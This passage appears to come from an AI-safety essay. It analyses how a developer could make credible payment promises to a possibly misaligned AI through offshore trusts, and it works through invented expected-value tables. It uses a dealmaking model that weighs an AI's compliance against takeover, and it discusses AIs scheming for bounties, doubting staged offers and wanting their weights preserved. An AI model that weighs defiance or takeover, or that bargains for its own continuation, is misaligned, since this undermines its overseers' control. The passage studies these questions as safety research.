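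The founders could prepare for this by choosing the next trustee at the start, having it open a bank account, and letting it take over without the old trustee's signature. The transfer might then take a day or two, but it would still fail if the new country was under the same pressure as the old one. Sheltering jurisdictions also cooperate with one another. The Insider reports that Swiss judges have approved a request from Jersey's prosecutors for bank records in the Abramovich case. The second country should therefore have different allies and a different source of income from the first, and preferably a bank that can pay the trust's bills without using dollars.

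## Which arrangement depends least on the home state, and what is it worth to an AI?

The running example can take three forms, which leave different parts of the arrangement within the home state's power. In the home version, the developer signs a contract under California law with a San Francisco foundation, keeps the $10 million in an American bank, and pays once people have judged the AI's conduct. The foreign-law version uses English law, London arbitration and the Cayman trustee, but the developer still keeps the money at home until people have judged the AI's conduct.

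In a prepaid version, the developer sends the $10 million to the trustee's bank in Singapore when it signs and keeps no power over the trust. The trustee spends the money for the AI only after certifiers outside the United States confirm that the AI cooperated.

| Hostility | Home version | Foreign-law version | Prepaid version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-recognition | A willing developer pays; nobody can force an unwilling one | A willing developer pays; the trustee can pursue an unwilling one's foreign assets | The trustee pays |
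| Prohibition | The developer may not pay | The debt probably survives, but the trustee must wait for a licence or find assets abroad | The trustee pays, if it can avoid American banks and staff |
| Compulsion | A court can freeze the money or take it back from the foundation | The developer keeps the money and may have to ask the arbitrators to end the claim | The developer asks for the money back and the trustee refuses, unless its own government gives way |

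The prepaid version depends least on the home state, because the developer has done its part before the hostility begins.

### An invented example

The probabilities in the next table are invented. Nobody has the data to estimate them, but they help show which assumptions matter. The last three columns give the chance that a cooperative AI benefits from the money.

| Home state's attitude | Probability | Home version | Foreign-law version | Prepaid version |
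|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not hostile | 60% | 90% | 90% | 85% |
| Non-recognition | 20% | 50% | 70% | 85% |
| Prohibition | 10% | 10% | 20% | 80% |
| Compulsion | 10% | 0% | 10% | 60% |

The prepaid version does slightly worse under a friendly government because a distant trustee is harder to supervise and the sheltering jurisdiction may stop protecting the arrangement. Under non-recognition, there is a 50% chance that the managers will still want to pay. If they refuse, the foreign-law version gives the trustee a 40% chance of collecting from assets abroad, which raises the total chance of payment from 50% to 70%.

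To get the expected value, multiply each attitude's probability by the chance of payment, add the results, and multiply by $10 million. For the home version:

$10 million × (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0) = $6.5 million

| | Home version | Foreign-law version | Prepaid version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value of a $10 million promise | $6.5 million | $7.1 million | $8.2 million |
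| Promise needed for an expected value of $10 million | $15.4 million | $14.1 million | $12.2 million |

Foreign law and arbitration add $0.6 million, and moving the money adds another $1.1 million. These figures assume that the AI values money in proportion to the amount and does not mind waiting.

Prepayment is the cheaper way to reassure the AI only if the developer puts the chance that a home promise will be paid above about 79%. A developer that prepays $12.2 million spends all of it, whereas one that promises $15.4 million at home spends nothing if a ban stops the payment. If the developer also puts the chance of payment at 65%, the home promise costs it $10 million on average, compared with $13.8 million if it puts the chance at 90%. Prepayment therefore suits a developer that is much more confident of payment than the AI is.

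### Changing one assumption at a time

| Changed assumption | Home version | Foreign-law version | Prepaid version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6.5m | $7.1m | $8.2m |
| The chance of hostility is 10% instead of 40% | $8.4m | $8.5m | $8.4m |
| The chance of hostility is 80% | $4.0m | $5.2m | $7.9m |
| Hostility never goes beyond non-recognition | $7.4m | $8.2m | $8.5m |
| Managers are 90% likely to pay despite non-recognition | $7.3m | $7.6m | $8.2m |
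| The developer can replace the trustee, so the prepaid money has a 10% chance under compulsion | $6.5m | $7.1m | $7.7m |
| The AI sees a 60% chance that the whole offer is staged | $2.6m | $2.8m | $3.3m |

An arrangement's value to an AI depends most on whether the AI believes the offer is real. An AI that seriously doubts the offer would value the prepaid trust about half as much as one that believes it would value an ordinary promise in the home state.

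The probability of hostility is the next most important factor, at least for money that stays in the United States. If it falls from 40% to 10%, the home version becomes worth more than the prepaid version was at 40%. A developer might therefore gain more by persuading legislators to tolerate these payments than by hiring Cayman lawyers. A foreign tribunal is most useful when payment is still legal, so foreign law helps most if hostility stays mild.

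A long wait could reverse the ranking. If the money had to stay for thirty years in a place with an additional 2% chance each year of turning unfavorable, the prepaid version would be worth only about $4.5 million. The home version would lose value too, because the United States could also become hostile during those thirty years.

### Would the difference change the AI's decision?

Nardo's *A Very Simple Model of AI Dealmaking* (2025) offers a way to find out. The model compares an AI's best plan within the rules with its best plan for defying them, such as trying to take over. Leaving out the possibility that a conflict destroys both sides, and assuming that a successful takeover would give the AI what it wants, its chances of achieving its goal are:

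Complying: *t* × *h* × (1 − *f*)

Defying: *s* + *t* × *h* × (1 − *s*) × (1 − *c*)

Here *t* is the credibility of the deal, *h* the chance that the promised payment would achieve the AI's goal, *f* the chance that people wrongly judge a compliant AI to have cheated, *s* the chance that defiance succeeds, and *c* the chance that people catch a defiant AI. The second part of the formula for defying covers the case where a defiant AI fails, goes uncaught and still collects the payment.

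Suppose *s* is 1%, *f* is 10% and *c* is 50%. If the payment would certainly achieve the goal, the AI should comply whenever credibility exceeds about 2.5%. All three versions easily pass that threshold, so the developer doesn't need to spend extra on legal fees. If the payment has only a one-in-thirty chance of achieving the goal, the threshold rises to about 74%, and only the prepaid version (82%) passes. The home version (65%) and the foreign-law version (71%) fall short. If the chance is much lower than one in thirty, even a perfectly credible promise is not enough.

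Jurisdiction therefore matters only for the fairly narrow group of AIs that find the payment just attractive enough. An AI that a small payment would satisfy doesn't need an offshore trust, and an ambitious one may refuse $10 million wherever the money is held. However, the model treats the goal as all-or-nothing, while most goals can be partly achieved.

*A Very Simple Model of AI Dealmaking* also allows for AIs that don't decide by calculation alone. An AI trained on human writing may be reluctant to cheat on a credible deal because people usually are. Only experiments could show how strong that reluctance is, or whether a foreign trust would increase it.

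### The AI stays at home

None of these versions moves the AI, so an American court or agency could still order the developer to delete the model or stop running it. How much this matters depends on what the developer promised.

| Promised benefit | What must stay available after the AI has cooperated |
|---|---|
| An immediate donation to a cause the AI chose | Nothing |
| Computing time for immediate use | The developer's computers, for hours or days |
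| Later spending on wishes the AI has recorded | The trustee, its bank and a tolerant sheltering jurisdiction |
| Later spending that the AI directs | All of those, plus the weights, computers and people's access to the AI |
| Continued operation | The weights, computers and permission to run the model throughout |

Some of the uses Redwood Research suggests for the money are in the lower rows. An AI might want computing time to reflect on its own values, or to have copies of itself run in a data centre on inputs it has chosen. The $10 million in Singapore could pay for the computers, but it could not replace deleted weights.

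Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the weights always survive under a friendly government, but only 90% of the time under non-recognition, 60% under prohibition and 20% under compulsion. For an AI that benefits only if somebody runs it later, the value of the prepaid version falls from $8.2 million to $7.2 million, and that of the home version from $6.5 million to $6.4 million. Moving the money then gains the AI about half as much as before.

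The developer could send a copy of the weights abroad while that was still legal. But the developer believes the model is misaligned, and theft of the copy could do far more harm than the loss of $10 million. Encryption would not solve this. If the developer kept the key, an American court could order the developer to withhold it, and if a foreign custodian had the key, the custodian could run the model without the developer's safeguards. A developer worried about an AI takeover should probably not send a copy, so it can't honestly promise the AI that it will survive even if the home state forbids it.

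### Payments that need no later permission

A completed donation avoids most of these problems. If the AI reveals a security hole on Monday, researchers confirm it on Tuesday and the developer pays a malaria charity on Wednesday, a law passed the following year could block little of the exchange. The government could punish the developer, but it would have trouble recovering money that the charity had already spent on mosquito nets. For an AI that cares about malaria, $8.2 million given that week is worth as much as the $10 million in the prepaid trust.

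Small grants of computing time can be just as quick. Transformer mentions anecdotal evidence that Claude, when free to use computing time as it likes, draws fractals such as the Mandelbrot set. A developer could let a model do this for an hour without a trustee or a foreign bank. The home state controls the computers, but it would have to intervene within that hour to stop it.

Quick payments suit AIs with near-term or modest wants. They are much less useful to an AI that wants influence over the distant future, and safety researchers have separate reasons to make such an AI wait. A commenter on *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* argued that nobody should pay until the most dangerous period is over and people are confident they can detect rogue AIs. The commenter thought 2029 would be much too early and suggested leaving the decision to the human proxies. Nardo agreed that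 AIs should not control large resources before then, but favored small, harmless payments in the meantime, such as $100 to a malaria charity, to set a precedent. The commenter accepted that example but worried that an unfamiliar charity could be part of "a weird long game".

The prepaid version partly reconciles these positions, because the developer gives up the money early and the AI benefits late. It protects the money against a change in the home state's law during the wait, but the certifiers would have to judge whether payment was safe as well as whether the AI had cooperated. An AI might reasonably fear that they would never judge payment safe.

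A developer could also combine the two methods. If it gave $2 million at once and prepaid $8 million to the trust, an AI that considered both equally valuable would value the package at about $8.6 million. The immediate payment would also give the AI some evidence about the rest.

### Several countries, or a few honest people

Splitting the $10 million equally among trustees in four countries leaves its expected value unchanged. If each trustee has an independent 82% chance of paying, the four shares are still worth $8.2 million together. But the chance that the AI gets nothing falls from 18% to about 0.1%, which a cautious AI might value highly. An AI that needed the full $10 million for a single project would be worse off, since its chance of getting the full amount would fall from 82% to 45%.

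The four trustees also share some risks. American pressure on dollar payments could affect all of them, and one frightening incident could turn all four governments against them. Spreading the arrangement helps most after the money has left the developer, because until then every trustee or proxy depends on the developer to pay.

In a comment, Nardo places the dealmaking schemes on a scale from legal rights held by the AIs themselves, through a foundation, to individual proxies. An AI should prefer the proxies if it doubts that courts will decide novel cases in its favor but trusts particular people to keep their word. Nardo suggests using whichever scheme the AIs say they find most convincing.

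In the invented example, honest managers at home can be worth more than foreign law, because they can keep a lawful promise without a court's permission. If they are 90% likely to pay despite non-recognition, the home version is worth $7.3 million, compared with $7.1 million for English law and London arbitration with ordinary managers.

But a director's good character gives much less protection when a court can compel the director to act, because honest directors also risk jail for contempt. Someone who values promises may also feel bound to obey the law, even a law they dislike. A person of unusual integrity is therefore best placed outside the home state, already holding the money.

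### What prepayment costs

If a hostile government cannot recall the money, the developer cannot recall it either, even if the AI cheats. The certifiers can refuse to release it, but the trust deed then has to provide for another recipient. If the money returns to the developer, an American court could order the developer to use its interest in the trust, and an unwilling developer has a reason to argue that the AI failed. Sending the money to a charity chosen in advance would be safer, but the developer would then lose $10 million whatever the AI did. If the AI had a 60% chance of cooperating, a conditional promise of the same amount that the developer always honored would cost $6 million on average.

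Releasing the money to the AI before anybody has checked its work would be worse, since a defiant AI would be paid too. In Nardo's model, making the promise more credible makes defiance more attractive if compliant AIs are less likely to pass inspection than defiant ones are to fail undetected. The developer should establish who will judge the AI, and how well they can do it, before it spends much on protecting the money.

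Reliable payment might also encourage the behavior it is meant to expose. Transformer describes a hypothetical offer of $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming. An AI could learn from such an offer to scheme, keep the evidence and sell it. It would be more likely to learn this if no government could stop the fund from paying, so the fund should probably pay only for evidence of conduct that predates the offer.

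A legislature that had never thought about payments to AIs might also become hostile on learning that a developer had put $10 million out of its reach for a system the developer believed to be misaligned. In the invented example, the AI would still choose the prepaid version even if this doubled the chance of hostility from 40% to 80%, because it would expect $7.9 million instead of $6.5 million at home. But other AIs would be worse off, because the expected value of each promise that another developer had left at home would fall from $6.5 million to $4.0 million. Those developers would also lose some of the cooperation they had hoped to buy.

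A developer could reduce this danger by showing the deed to regulators before signing, limiting the trust to a list of harmless purposes, and explaining how the AI's disclosures could benefit public safety. The developer would lose the advantage of surprise, and officials might forbid the payment, but a scheme that works only if the government doesn't notice it is a poor basis for a promise meant to last decades.

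### Could the AI check that any of it exists?

Almost everything the AI knows about the trust comes from training data and inputs that the developer can alter. Developers also routinely test models in invented situations, so Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* says it is very reasonable for AIs to distrust what people show them. Alexa Pan, who studies dealmaking at Redwood, told Transformer that developers have a particular incentive to trick AIs into revealing misalignment. A fake $10 million offer would be an obvious way to do this.

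A foreign arrangement gives the AI more to verify. It already knows from its training that American courts enforce contracts between people. To rely on the prepaid trust, it must also believe that the Cayman deed is genuine, that the money is in Singapore, and that no secret letter lets the developer dismiss the trustee. A developer could easily forge the deed and a bank statement.

The more access an AI has to the outside world, the harder the deception would be. In a comment on *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, Nardo contrasts an AI whose developer filters and edits everything it reads with one that uses the internet freely. Faking an email is much easier than faking a live video call, and faking the whole internet is harder still. An AI with wide access could question the trustee, look for the charity's published accounts and check what it found against what it learned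 in training. That access would also make the AI harder to monitor, so developers are least likely to grant it to models they already suspect.

Redwood Research proposes three policies that would help:

1. The company never deceives AIs about deals, and never tests them on fake versions of situations in which it may want to make a real one.
2. It announces an "honesty string", a piece of text that it will use only when everything it tells the model is true. It blocks outside users from sending the string.
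3. It compensates AIs that harm their own interests by helping people, especially if someone deceived them.

Under the first policy, the company would also avoid faking offers from well-meaning third parties, which should include the Cayman trustee. A digital signature would be a natural alternative to the honesty string, but Redwood Research knows of no way for a language model to check one without outside tools, which a developer could tamper with. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* similarly aims to let models trust a company's honest offers and what it tells them about whether an offer is in their interests.

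An honesty policy would do more for the AI than any choice of law, if the developer kept to it. In the invented example, raising the AI's belief in the offer from 40% to 80% would double the value of every version, increasing the prepaid trust's value from $3.3 million to $6.6 million. But the policy depends on the home state. An American court could freeze the money and forbid the developer to tell the AI. The compensation policy would also require the developer to save the model's weights and the records of what happened, which would be on computers in the United States.
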